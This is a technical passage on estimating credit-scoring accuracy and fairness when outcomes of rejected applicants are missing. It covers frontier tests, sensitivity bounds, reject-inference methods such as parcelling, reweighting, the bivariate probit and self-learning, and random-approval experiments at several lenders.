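In general, the lender can prove that approving a cell is more accurate than rejecting it only if labelled repayers make up more than half of the cell. For a cell that the current rule approves, the lender can prove that rejecting it would be more accurate only if labelled defaulters make up more than half. Neither proof is possible if half or fewer of the cell's applicants have labels.

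### One alternative that is better for both groups

The alternative must also not increase the approval gap, so finding a cell like the first one is not enough. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, the current rule approves more of group A, and the first cell contains 100 people from group A and 50 from group B. Approving the whole cell would increase accuracy in both groups but widen the approval gap by five percentage points.

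The lender can offset this with a second cell of 75 people from group A and 25 from group B, all of whom the current rule approves. The lender has labels for 80% of them, and 60% of those defaulted, so at least 48% of the cell would default. In the worst case, everyone without a label would repay, so rejecting the whole cell would be correct for 48% of people and approving it would be correct for 52%. Switching to rejection therefore loses at most four correct predictions per 100 people.

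| Effect of approving the first cell and rejecting the second | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approvals | +100 − 75 = +25 | +50 − 25 = +25 |
| Smallest gain in correct predictions | 44 − 3 = 41 | 22 − 1 = 21 |

Whatever the missing outcomes are, the approval gap stays the same and accuracy rises by at least 4.1 points in group A and 2.1 points in group B, so the current rule is not on the frontier.

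The lender can be sure of this even though it knows little about the accuracy of either rule. If the current rule has the accuracy bounds given earlier, its accuracy in group A is between 68% and 88%, and the alternative's is between 74.6% and 94.6%. Although these ranges overlap, the lender can compare the rules because they disagree about only 25 of the 200 unlabelled people in group A. The outcomes of the other 175 affect both rules' accuracy equally, so the alternative is more accurate by between 4.1 and 9.1 points.

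Liu and colleagues turn this search into a calculation that works for any number of cells:

1. Fill in the missing labels with the current rule's decisions.
2. Choose how much weight to give to errors in group A and errors in group B, with the two weights adding up to 1, and how heavily to penalise the approval gap.
3. In each cell, check whether the opposite decision would have a lower weighted cost. Add up these possible savings across all the cells.
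4. Look for the weights that make the total as small as possible.

If some choice of weights brings the total to zero, the current rule already makes the best decision in every cell under those weights, and it could be on the frontier. The penalty must discourage the gap in its current direction. Otherwise a rule could pass this test by being rewarded for favouring one group. Liu and colleagues add a term to the total to prevent this.

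If the smallest total, J*, is above zero, no completion puts the current rule on the frontier. The weights from step 4 then also give the better rule, which makes the decision with the lower weighted penalty in each cell. Liu and colleagues prove that, under every completion, this one rule increases accuracy in each group by at least J* and leaves the approval gap no larger than before. No other rule that is at least as fair can guarantee a bigger gain for whichever group gains less.

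### What the test leaves open

A rule that fails the test can be improved, but a rule that passes is not necessarily good, because it passes if any completion of the missing labels, however implausible, would put it on the frontier. If the lender has labels for less than half of the applicants in every cell of both groups, every rule that makes a definite decision in each cell passes. The German bank in Bücker's reanalysis accepted 41% of its applicants, so its rules could fail the test only because of cells where its acceptance rate had been much higher than usual.

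Liu and colleagues prove the result only for binary outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of correct predictions and fairness by statistical parity. If fairness were measured by equal opportunity, the third coordinate would also depend on the missing labels. They also require every cell to contain people from both groups and some labelled cases of each outcome. A lender that applied a strict cut-off in the past does not meet this condition, because some of its cells have no labels. The theorem also assumes that applicants' features vary finely enough to make near-ties between approving and rejecting rare, so the large cells in the example are a simplification.

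The October 2026 draft does not apply the test to real data, and the statistical methods for running it on a finite sample are still in progress. How often the test would find an improvable rule in practice is therefore unknown.

The trade-off between accuracy and fairness is harder to recover than a verdict on one rule. Liu and colleagues describe the set of all results that lie on the frontier under at least one completion of the missing outcomes, or come arbitrarily close to doing so. A lender who treats the edge of this set as the trade-off could be looking at an impossible curve, because different points on it may need different completions, and there may be no single completion that produces them all.

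### What stronger assumptions add

If outcomes are missing at random, unlabelled applicants repay at the same rate as labelled ones with the same features. In the cell with labels for 30% of applicants, the repayment rate is then 80% instead of somewhere between 24% and 94%. Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier is then known up to sampling error, as long as every type of applicant had some chance of being labelled. They estimate it by weighting each labelled applicant by one divided by their chance of being labelled, so each labelled applicant in the 30% cell counts as about 3.3 applicants.

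This result also covers other ways of measuring loss, and it can be used to test statistically whether some rule is at least as good on all three coordinates. In its simplest form, it assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of a label whichever group they belong to. A lender that discriminated directly would violate this assumption. Liu and colleagues note that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that outcomes are missing at random within each group and that every type of applicant in each group had some chance of a label.

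There is a lot of room between assuming nothing and assuming that outcomes are missing at random. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the analyst choose a point in between. They write δ(x) for the difference in default rates between unfunded and funded applicants with the same features x:

δ(x) = P(default | unfunded, x) − P(default | funded, x)

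The default rate among all applicants with features x is then the rate among the funded ones plus δ(x) times the unfunded share. Setting δ(x) to zero gives the missing-at-random answer, and allowing every possible value gives the worst-case bounds. The analyst might make an intermediate assumption, that unfunded applicants are between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

In the cell where 30% of applicants have labels, 20% of the labeled applicants defaulted. If Γ is 2, the default rate among the other 70% is between 20% and 40%. The rate for the whole cell is then between 20% and 34%, so at least 66% would repay, and approving the cell is more accurate than rejecting it. This could not be proved without the assumption, and it holds until Γ reaches about 3.1. The lender and its critics can then argue about whether rejected applicants might be more than three times as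 likely to default as similar people who got loans.

The limit can be based partly on data rather than on judgement alone. For example, the lender may be able to observe a proxy outcome for everyone, such as default on a credit card. Suppose that card default matches loan default for 90% of funded applicants and would do so for 90% of unfunded ones, and that 5% of unfunded applicants defaulted on their cards. Then between 5% and 15% of the unfunded applicants would have defaulted on the loan. Random assignment of cases to different decision-makers can also provide limits.

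Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third received funding, and 2.0% of funded loans defaulted within five months. Some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor had made a better one, which the bank's records would not necessarily show. The researchers trained a risk score on funded loans and calculated how its measured performance would change with Γ.

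| Measure of the risk score | Missing at random (Γ = 1) | With hidden differences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (Γ = 2) |
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (Γ = 1.5) |

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise). AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An error of 0.143 is surprisingly high for such a rare outcome, since predicting 2% for every funded applicant would give an error of about 0.02, so the way the range widens is more informative than its level. For AUC, allowing for fairly modest hidden differences makes it unclear whether the score is close to useless or moderately good.

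The same applies to differences between groups. If outcomes were missing at random, the error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with above-median incomes. The two groups' error ranges begin to overlap when Γ reaches 1.69. Claiming that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants therefore requires assuming that unfunded applicants are less than 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Overlap matters here, unlike in the comparison of two rules, because the two income groups consist of different people. Whether the score seems worse for poorer applicants also depends on the measure, since the AUC was almost the same for both groups (0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher incomes).

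Hidden differences between funded and unfunded applicants can affect who gets a loan, as well as how well a score appears to work. Suppose 10% of funded applicants default in each of two types, but the bank funded 90% of the first type and 10% of the second. If Γ is 2, meaning that unfunded applicants would default at most twice as often as funded ones of the same type, the default rate among all applicants could be as high as 11% for the first type and 19% for the second. The ordinary score treats the two types as equally risky, but a cautious lender would rank the second as riskier. Rambachan and colleagues compared the ordinary score with one based on these upper limits. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

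They also derive a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive, which is to choose the decision with the better worst case. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and the two kinds of correct decision are equally good, the lender should approve a cell when the midpoint of its possible repayment rates is above 50%. With no assumptions, the 30%-labelled cell has a range of 24% to 94%, with a midpoint of 59%. Approving everyone in it would be right for at least 24% of them, whereas rejecting everyone might be right for only 6%, so under this rule the lender should approve the cell.

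Under Liu and colleagues' standard, a lender that currently rejects the cell has no proven reason to change. Their test favors the existing rule when the evidence is inconclusive, while the worst-case rule ignores the lender's current decision. The data don't determine which standard to use. A regulator who has to show that a rule can be improved may prefer Liu and colleagues' test, and a lender designing a new rule may prefer the worst-case rule.

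### Equally accurate models with different disparities

A lender may also want to know how much fairness it can gain without losing accuracy. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still make different predictions for individuals. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* presents a method that searches all models of a given type whose average loss is within a chosen distance of an existing model's. The method finds the ones with the smallest and largest differences between groups.

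The researchers first tried this on the COMPAS data from Broward County. They considered models that used only age and number of prior offences and whose loss was within about 1% of COMPAS's. The difference between the average predictions for black and white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120 across these models, compared with 0.194 for COMPAS. Some of the models had no average difference and were about as accurate as COMPAS. But among defendants who did reoffend, the smallest difference was 0.049, and among those who did not, it was 0.044. The researchers could reduce these two disparities, but removing them would have made the predictions worse. The data omit defendants who remained in custody, and the analysis does not correct for this.

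The second application does address selective labels. It uses 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank from people who were not already customers. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those funded. The aim was to reduce the difference in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions while keeping the overall loss about the same.

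Since nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid, the researchers had to simulate part of the data. They used a fifth of the applications to estimate each applicant's chance of funding and chance of default, then simulated funding decisions and outcomes from those estimates. They trained some models only on the applicants funded in the simulation and others on all applicants, with predicted default risks in place of the missing outcomes. They could then test every model on all the held-out applicants.

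Searching among models trained on all applicants reduced the regional difference while keeping AUC about the same as the benchmark's. These models also had a higher AUC than every model trained only on funded cases, and only one of those had a smaller regional difference. The improvements are modest in absolute terms, since the labels on the results chart run from 0.66 to 0.70 for AUC and from 0 to 0.04 for the regional difference.

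When the researchers tested the same models only on funded applicants, the regional differences looked smaller for every method. AUC looked too high for the models trained on funded cases, with or without reweighting. A lender that tested only on its borrowers would have thought such a model was fairer and more accurate than it was. It could have corrected the fairness estimate without any new outcomes, because a difference in average predictions depends only on the applicants' files. AUC is harder to correct because calculating it requires outcomes.

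The experiment cannot show whether the method would work as well on the bank's real applicants. Its artificial funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the outcomes were missing at random by design. If the real outcomes are not missing at random, the lender may no longer know which models are equally accurate. Suppose two approval rules disagree about 5% of all applicants, and the lender has no outcomes for those applicants. The rules are equally accurate on the labelled cases, but either one could be up to five percentage points more accurate than the other across all applicants.

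## Statistical imputation: how lenders estimate the outcomes of people they rejected

A lender building a scorecard, a model that turns an application into a risk score, usually wants a single default estimate for each applicant instead of a range. Reject-inference methods provide one by filling in the missing outcomes or by counting some borrowers more than once. Either way, the lender must assume something about how often the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

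Suppose a lender sorts applicants into bands by predicted risk. One band contains 200 accepted applicants, 20 of whom defaulted, and 100 rejected applicants. Four common methods give this band four different default rates.

| Method | Rejects counted as defaulters | Default rate for the band |
|---|---|---|
| Label all rejects as bad | 100 | 40% |
| Hard cut-off at 50% | 0 | 6.7% |
| Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 | 15 | 11.7% |
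| Reweighting | 10 | 10% |

The true rate could be anywhere from 6.7% to 40%, so the first two methods give the two ends of the possible range.

### Giving each rejected applicant a label

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad is reasonable only if nearly all of them would have defaulted. The labelling has the same effect as treating the placeholder zeros as defaults. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, list it among the naive strategies.

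In hard-cutoff augmentation, the lender fits a default model to its accepted applicants, predicts each reject's chance of default, labels rejects above a chosen cut-off as bad and the rest as good, and then refits the model on all applicants. In the example, the predictions for the 100 rejects are all close to 10%, so a cut-off of 50% labels all of them good. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that this rounding biases a logistic model even when outcomes are missing at random and the dataset is very large. The refitted model's predictions are too close to 0 and 1. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, add that the standard errors are too small because the lender treats guesses as observations.

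Parcelling avoids the rounding by labelling only a share of each band as bad:

1. Fit a default model to the accepted applicants and use it to score everyone.
2. Divide the scores into bands and find the default rate among the accepted applicants in each.
3. Multiply that rate by a factor to get an assumed default rate for the band's rejects.
4. Label that share of the rejects as bad, choosing them at random, and the rest as good.
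5. Refit the model on all applicants.

In the example, an analyst who believes that rejected applicants default 1.5 times as often as accepted ones would assume a default rate of 15% and label 15 of the 100 rejects as bad. The band would then have 35 defaults among 300 people, or 11.7%. The analyst can't estimate the factor of 1.5 from the data, because a factor of 3, which would give 16.7%, fits the 200 repayment records equally well.

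According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), the factors come from expert experience and are usually larger in riskier bands. The reasoning is that a lender who accepted someone with a poor score probably had a good reason that the score missed, so rejects with the same score are likely to be worse risks. Parcelling can therefore adjust for outcomes that are missing not at random, but the analyst decides the size of the adjustment. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe a factor of 1.15 in every band as common in-house practice, which would give 10.5% here. They note that the lender can't estimate the factor from its data or test it.

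The right factor may also differ between groups. Suppose loan officers rejected some members of one group for reasons unrelated to repayment. Those people would default no more often than accepted applicants with the same score, so their factor should be 1. Using 1.5 for everyone would wrongly count an extra five of every 100 of them as defaulters, and the new model could then overestimate the group's risk.

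A lender can't reliably measure accuracy with filled-in labels. A rule that approves everyone in the band is correct for 90% of the accepted applicants, and with the parcelled labels it appears to be correct for 88.3% of all 300. Its real accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 93.3%. Ehrhardt and colleagues call performance figures based on inferred outcomes deceptive.

### Letting accepted applicants stand in for rejected ones

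Reweighting, which lenders also call augmentation, leaves the missing outcomes blank and weights each accepted applicant by one divided by their estimated chance of acceptance, or propensity. In the example, the lender accepted 200 of 300 people, so each accepted applicant counts as 1.5 people and the 20 defaults count as 30. (This 1.5 is unrelated to the parcelling factor.) The default rate stays at 10% because the method assumes that accepted and rejected applicants in the same band default equally often. Some lenders use bands of predicted risk, as here, and others use bands of predicted acceptance.

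The weights can become extreme. In an illustration by Banasik and Crook, a simulated lender accepted 1,289 of 6,446 applications. Only 167 of the accepted applicants were in the bands where rejection was more likely, and they had to represent all 5,157 people in those bands. In the lowest band, 37 accepted applicants represented 4,641 people, or about 125 each, so a few unusual borrowers could have a large effect on the model. The method also cannot represent people the lender never finances, such as the jobless applicants Ehrhardt and colleagues mention.

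### When a model of accepted applicants needs no correction

If outcomes are missing at random, a lender may be able to ignore its rejects. A logistic model estimates the odds of default from an applicant's features. Selecting applicants on those features changes how many of each type the lender sees, but not the odds of default for any type.

Suppose each year of credit history halves the odds of default, from 1 to 1 for newcomers down to 1 to 16 for people with four years. The lender accepts only people with three or four years, whose odds are 1 to 8 and 1 to 16. A logistic model fitted to these borrowers estimates that each year halves the odds, so it predicts odds of 1 to 1 for newcomers, or a 50% chance of default. That prediction is correct even though the lender never accepted a newcomer, and adding rejected applicants' files would not improve it.

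This requires the model to be correctly specified, meaning that the true odds follow its formula for everyone. If newcomers' true odds were 3 to 1, a 75% chance, the lender's data would look the same but the prediction of 50% would be wrong. Reweighting can help a misspecified model by making it fit better where rejects are common. Ehrhardt and colleagues add that the result does not extend to decision trees, which can be biased even when outcomes are missing at random.

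They also prove that fuzzy augmentation has no effect on a logistic model. Fuzzy augmentation adds each rejected applicant to the training data as partly a defaulter and partly a repayer, in the proportions the model predicts. Refitting then returns the original model, because the added data match its predictions exactly.

A correct model can still have a misleading accuracy figure. Suppose equal numbers of people with zero, one, two, three and four years of history apply, and a rule predicts that all of them will repay. Its expected accuracy is 91.5% among accepted applicants and 75.9% among all applicants. Chen and Åstebro (2005) explain in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference* that if outcomes are missing at random, dropping the rejects is valid for estimating the regression, but not for estimating quantities such as the overall default rate.

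### Modelling what the loan officer knew

When officers use information that is not in the file, a lender can try to model the acceptance decision along with the outcome. The best-known approach is economist James Heckman's two-step method. It assumes that acceptance depends on the file and on an unrecorded component, such as the officer's impression, that is normally distributed across applicants.

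In the first step, the lender estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance from the file. If the officer accepted someone with a 10% chance, the unrecorded component was probably very favourable, on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with only about 0.2 for someone accepted with a 90% chance. In the second step, the lender adds this average to the outcome model as a feature. Its coefficient measures how strongly the officer's unrecorded reasons are related to repayment.

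Heckman's method was designed for continuous outcomes such as wages, whereas default is a yes-or-no outcome. The bivariate probit estimates two equations together instead:

accept if f₂(X₂) + ε₂ ≥ 0

default if f₁(X₁) + ε₁ ≥ 0

X₂ and X₁ are the recorded features that affect acceptance and default, respectively, and ε₂ and ε₁ are the unrecorded components. The model also estimates ρ, the correlation between ε₂ and ε₁. If ρ is negative, applicants whom officers favoured for unrecorded reasons were less likely to default than their recorded features would predict.

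Banasik and Crook explain that the correction helps only when officers overrode the old score using information that affects default and is missing from the new model. It does not help the lender described earlier, which followed its old score exactly but left court judgments out of the new model, because that lender's acceptance equation has no unrecorded component for ρ to measure.

The method also needs a feature that affected acceptance but has no separate effect on default. Without one, the estimate of ρ depends entirely on the assumption that the unrecorded components are normally distributed, which the lender cannot check for people it rejected.

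### Training on the model's own predictions

In self-learning, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejects, and keeps only the most confident predictions as labels. The lender adds those labeled rejects to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats the process until no rejects or confident predictions remain.

One method trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and retrains it with those predictions as outcomes. This assumes that accepted and rejected applicants come from the same distribution, which is unlikely because the lender selected whom to accept. If the first model wrongly predicts that some type of rejected applicant would repay, the next round of training counts those people as repayers, and the retrained model assigns that type an even higher probability of repayment.

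Kozodoi and colleagues try to limit such errors. Their version drops the rejects least like the accepted applicants, for whom predictions are unreliable, and those most like them, who would add little. It labels the rest with a simple logistic model, whose probabilities tend to be better calibrated than those of the more powerful model used for the final scorecard. It can also add proportionately more bad labels than good ones, since rejects probably default more often. The modeller must choose the size of this adjustment, like the parcelling factor, because it can't be estimated from the accepted applicants' outcomes. A later version added more corrections for sampling bias.

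### Hand and Henley's objection

The difficulty common to these methods is the subject of Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*. For applicants with features x, the default rate is:

P(default | x) = P(default | accepted, x) × P(accepted | x) + P(default | rejected, x) × P(rejected | x)

As with population accuracy, the lender is missing only one term, which here is P(default | rejected, x). In the band of 300, the default rate is two-thirds of 10% plus one-third of the unknown rate among rejected applicants. The lender can't calculate that rate from the same data, so it must either assume something it cannot test or get information from elsewhere.

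Gayler (2017), in *A case study of reject inference*, also argues that methods using only the lender's own data should not work in principle, because they add no information. He acknowledges that practitioners generally think these methods work well enough. That may be true where the methods' assumptions are roughly right, but the lender cannot check those assumptions from its own records.

Rejected applicants' files can improve a model if the lender makes further assumptions about them. Ehrhardt and colleagues assumed that the features of repayers and of defaulters each follow a normal distribution. Files from applicants whose outcomes are unknown can then help to estimate the two distributions. In simulations where this assumption was true, the resulting model overtook logistic regression as the simulated lender became stricter. The improvement came from the assumption, which may not hold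 for real applicants.

Outside information usually means credit-bureau records of how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. These records contain real outcomes, but only for people who got credit somewhere else, perhaps on different terms. Chen and Åstebro mention legal restrictions, cost and data quality as further problems, and Ehrhardt and colleagues note that such data are unavailable in France. Chen and Åstebro's method gives each rejected applicant an assumed chance of default, based partly on trends across the lender's score bands and partly on figures from when the lender built the original scorecard. They weighted the two sources equally in their test, another choice that the data do not determine.

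### How a shadow variable could reveal the missing outcomes

Some statisticians have looked for the missing information in a feature called a shadow variable. It must predict the outcome (relevance), but it must be unrelated to acceptance among people with the same outcome and the same other features (exclusion). The bivariate probit needs almost the reverse, a feature that affects acceptance but not default.

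Suppose 2,000 applicants have identical files except that half pay their phone bill by direct debit. Direct debit predicts repayment, but the lender ignored it. Among the 1,000 with direct debit, the lender accepted 720 who repaid and 40 who defaulted. Among the other 1,000, it accepted 480 who repaid and 160 who defaulted.

Let a be the share of would-be repayers that the lender accepted and b the share of would-be defaulters. By exclusion, these shares are the same in both groups, so:

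720/a + 40/b = 1,000

480/a + 160/b = 1,000

The only solution is a = 80% and b = 40%, so the first group contained 100 would-be defaulters and the second contained 400. Without seeing any rejected applicant's outcome, the lender has worked out that the default rate is 25% among all applicants, compared with 14.3% among the accepted ones.

If direct debit were unrelated to repayment, both groups would give the same equation. With 600 accepted repayers and 100 accepted defaulters in each group, it would be 600/a + 100/b = 1,000. The previous answer fits, but so does a = b = 70%, which would mean that acceptance was unrelated to repayment. When a feature predicts repayment only weakly, the two equations are nearly identical, and a few chance defaults can change the answer completely.

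### The German bank's missing shadow variable

Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer (2013), in *Reject inference in consumer credit scoring with nonignorable missing data*, applied this idea to the German bank described earlier, which accepted 4,000 of its 9,780 applicants. They reported that the correction made a statistically and economically significant difference to the model's estimates, and concluded that lenders should not ignore refused customers. Bücker and Krämer (2011) had proposed a formal test of whether the outcomes were missing not at random in a working paper of the same title.

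The shadow variable was the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address. It was the weakest predictor of acceptance among the bank's 13 characteristics, so it seemed to satisfy the exclusion condition. The corrected model estimated that, among people with the same file, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for someone who would default.

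Bücker, a co-author of the original study, reproduced its results almost exactly and then checked relevance, which the study had not done. Among accepted applicants, months at the address had virtually no connection with repayment. Its test statistic was 0.33. The standard for a usable shadow variable is 10, and an unrelated variable would score 1 on average. The bank's data was therefore close to the case where the two equations are the same.

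The corrected estimate is correspondingly uncertain. Bücker's 95% range for the odds ratio runs from about 1.6, which would mean the bank's unrecorded information barely mattered, to about 630,000, which would mean it almost perfectly separated repayers from defaulters. The 99% range extends down to zero, so it includes the possibility that outcomes were missing at random. Bücker does not claim that these ranges have exactly the stated coverage, because standard methods for calculating them can fail when a shadow variable is weak.

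No other characteristic would have worked better. Four of the 13 characteristics passed a test of exclusion, but none of those four scored above 3.0 for relevance. Only the credit-bureau score exceeded 10 for relevance, and it was among the three characteristics that most affected acceptance. Bücker found the same problem in the Lending Club data, where all six characteristics failed the exclusion test.

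He argues that this is to be expected. A lender that builds a scorecard to predict default will use any feature that helps, so a relevant feature will also influence acceptance and violate exclusion, even if the scorecard uses only part of its predictive power. A usable feature would have to predict default in a way the scorecard could not represent, such as a U-shaped effect that a linear scorecard misses. His proof is limited, however, because it assumes that anything besides the score that affects acceptance is unrelated to repayment. Under that assumption, outcomes are missing at random given the lender's features, and no shadow variable is needed. The argument is still plausible for a lender whose officers have private information, unless the officers' decisions happen to cancel out the score's use of the feature.

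The bank also accepted only 6.5% of new customers, compared with 63.4% of existing ones. Under the corrected model, the weighted data contained about as much information as a simple sample of 154 applications. Leaving out the 3,872 new customers would make the weights less extreme, but the bank most needs to estimate those customers' outcomes.

Bücker therefore tried a limited assumption instead of a shadow variable. He assumed that, among the 5,908 existing customers, someone who would repay was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as someone with the same file who would default. Nine scorecard coefficients were statistically significant when estimated from accepted applicants alone. Under this assumption, and after allowing for sampling error, he could be confident of the sign of only one of them, the coefficient for the lowest credit-bureau class.

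## Experiments: lenders that approved applicants they would normally reject

A lender can measure population accuracy directly if it approves some applicants at random. It might approve 2,000 people without looking at their scores, wait for the loans to fall due, and count how many outcomes its model predicted correctly. Because the sample is random, the share of correct predictions is an unbiased estimate of the share among all applicants. The lender doesn't have to assume anything about why outcomes are usually missing.

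A lender can also keep its normal policy and approve a random sample of the people it would otherwise reject. In the earlier example, a new model was right for 500 of the 600 applicants the lender accepted, and its accuracy on all 1,000 was unknown. Suppose the lender also approves 100 of the 400 rejects at random, and the model is right for 53 of them. Each of the 100 represents four rejects, so the 53 correct predictions count as 212. Adding these to the 500, the lender estimates that the model is right for 712 of the 1,000 applicants, or 71.2%, with a margin of error of about four points. Unlike the weights in reject inference, the weight of four is exact, because the lender chose the probability of approval itself.

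Such samples are rare because many of the extra loans go to people who default. They also leave out people who never applied, and they show only how applicants repay on the terms they were offered.

### A lender that accepted almost everyone

One British lender occasionally accepted nearly every applicant and absorbed the losses to collect data that needed no reject inference. Banasik, Crook and Thomas studied a sample of 12,208 of these applicants in *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (2003), and Banasik and Crook used it again in later papers. About 35% of the applicants defaulted, meaning the lender sent their accounts for debt recovery within 12 months.

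The lender also recorded which applicants it would normally have accepted, about two-thirds of them. A model trained only on those applicants predicted repayment among all applicants as well as a model trained on all of them. Nearly 30% of the normally accepted applicants defaulted, and Banasik and Crook think this already gave the model enough information about bad borrowers.

The researchers had to invent an acceptance score to study stricter lenders. They fitted the score to the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales. They then trained models on the top 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of that ranking, and on everyone.

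| Applicants accepted | Accuracy on accepted applicants | Accuracy on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 89.3% | 70.2% |
| Top 40% | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Top 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| Top 80% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Everyone | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The strictest lender's model had the highest labelled-case accuracy, 89.3%, and the lowest population accuracy. It was right about 576 of the 645 accepted applicants in the test, only one more than if it had predicted repayment for everyone, since 575 of them repaid.

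Predicting that every applicant will repay is right about 66.6% of the time. Training on all applicants instead of the top 20% raised accuracy by 3.5 points, from 70.2% to 73.7%. The strictest lender could have gained 2.4 of those points without learning anything about individual rejects, by moving its model's cut-off until the share of predicted defaults matched the true share among all applicants. It could have estimated that true share from a fairly small random sample.

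That result depends on how the researchers coded the features. When Banasik and Crook split the features into 105 categories in *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, the gap between the two models grew to 5.3 points, and correcting the cut-off closed only 0.9 points of it. Closing the rest required a better ranking of applicants. Both gaps probably overstate the effect of selection, because the strictest lender's model had 1,289 training cases and the model for all applicants had 6,446.

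The standard corrections closed almost none of the gap. The 2003 paper found a slight improvement from the bivariate probit, which models acceptance and default together. In the later test, Banasik and Crook found almost no correlation between the unrecorded influences on acceptance and default, so the method had little to correct. For the strictest lender, the method left AUC at 0.784 and lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 69.8%.

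Reweighting made the predictions worse. AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.736 for the strictest lender and from 0.793 to 0.708 for the lender that accepted 40%. The 37 accepted applicants who represented 4,641 people in the earlier illustration were poor substitutes because 84% of them repaid, compared with 61% of the people the lender rejected. Using both corrections together reduced the strictest lender's accuracy to 56.8%, well below the accuracy of predicting that everyone will repay.

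Small differences between methods mean little here, since each accuracy figure for all applicants has a standard error of about 0.8 points. But models with fairly similar accuracy can reject different people. *Lean Models and Reject Inference* compared a model trained on the top 20% with one trained on everyone. With their cut-offs matched, each model predicted 1,076 defaults among 3,222 test applicants, but only 758 of these were the same people. The models gave different predictions for 636 people, nearly a fifth of the total, although their accuracy differed by only 4.5 points.

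### Orders that employees approved against the score

Lenders can also learn how people with bad scores repay from manual overrides, although these do not produce a random sample. *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability* (Verstraeten and Van den Poel, 2005) studied a Belgian mail-order company that sold goods on credit. Employees reviewed certain orders regardless of their score and approved 2,009 that the score had rejected. Of these, 5.3% ended in default, compared with 1.6% of the orders that the company accepted on the score alone. A model trained on orders with acceptable scores had an AUC about eight points lower on the overrides than on orders like those it was trained on.

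Verstraeten and Van den Poel then compared two models, each trained on 7,622 orders so that sample size could not explain the difference. One used only orders that the score had accepted. The other included 1,005 overrides, so that their share of the sample matched the share of all orders that the score rejected. Including them raised AUC from 0.749 to 0.755 and profit by about 0.4%. When they also used the mixed data to choose the model's variables, the profit gain rose to 1%, but AUC was no better than without the overrides.

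They estimate that perfect reject inference could add at most 1% at this company, before the cost of getting the outcomes. This limit rose to about 3% when they treated 30% of orders as rejected instead of 13%. The true limit could be higher, because employees refused another 3,228 of the orders that the score had rejected. Nobody knows whether those customers would have repaid, and they may have been riskier than the ones the employees approved.

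This comparison requires outcomes for rejected applicants. *Reject inference in application scorecards* (Nguyen, 2016) used data from a French consumer bank that rejected 142,571 of 198,587 applications, and tested the models only on approved loans. Parcelling narrowed the gap between training and test performance, but only by lowering training performance, while test performance stayed the same. Nguyen credits parcelling with reducing overfitting because of this narrower gap.

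### Random approvals at a Spanish micro-lender

Kozodoi and colleagues had a random sample from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data cover 2013 to 2019. Monedo accepted 39,579 applications using a scorecard, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random without scoring them. A loan counted as bad if the customer fell behind for at least three consecutive months. The bad rate was 39% among the applicants accepted by scorecard and 66% in the random sample.

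Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the 39% and 66% figures apply to the same applicant pool, between about 73% and 84% of the rejects would have been bad. But the files contain a larger share of accepted applicants than that pool. Accepted applications outnumber rejected ones in the files by more than two to one, so even if every reject had been bad, the combined bad rate would be only 58%, below the pool's 66%. A lender that combined such files to represent its applicants would underestimate their risk.

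The researchers kept the random sample for testing. They used it to compare ways of training a scorecard and to see how closely a lender without such a sample could have estimated the scorecard's performance.

### Labelling only a few rejected applicants

Their training method, bias-aware self-learning, extends the self-learning approach described earlier. The settings below are the ones they selected for Monedo's data.

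1. Measure how similar each rejected applicant is to the accepted ones and drop the least similar 1%.
2. Draw a random 30% of the remaining rejects and score them with a simple logistic model trained on accepted applicants.
3. Label the safest 1% of this draw as good and the riskiest 2% as bad, and leave the others unlabelled.
4. Add the newly labelled rejects to the training data and train the scorecard, a more powerful model made of many decision trees.
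5. Estimate the scorecard's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together. Repeat from step 2 while it improves, for at most five rounds, and keep the best scorecard.

With 18,047 rejects, the first round adds only about 160 labels.

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among the safest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 0.7984 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejects as bad | 0.6676 | 31.4% |
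| Bivariate probit | 0.7444 | 30.2% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.8033 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.8038 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.8040 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.8166 | 22.1% |

The last column averages the bad rates Monedo would have had if it had approved the safest 20% to 40% of applicants. By this measure, bias-aware self-learning would have prevented about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Five of the nine correction methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tested had a worse average rank across four performance measures than ignoring the rejects.

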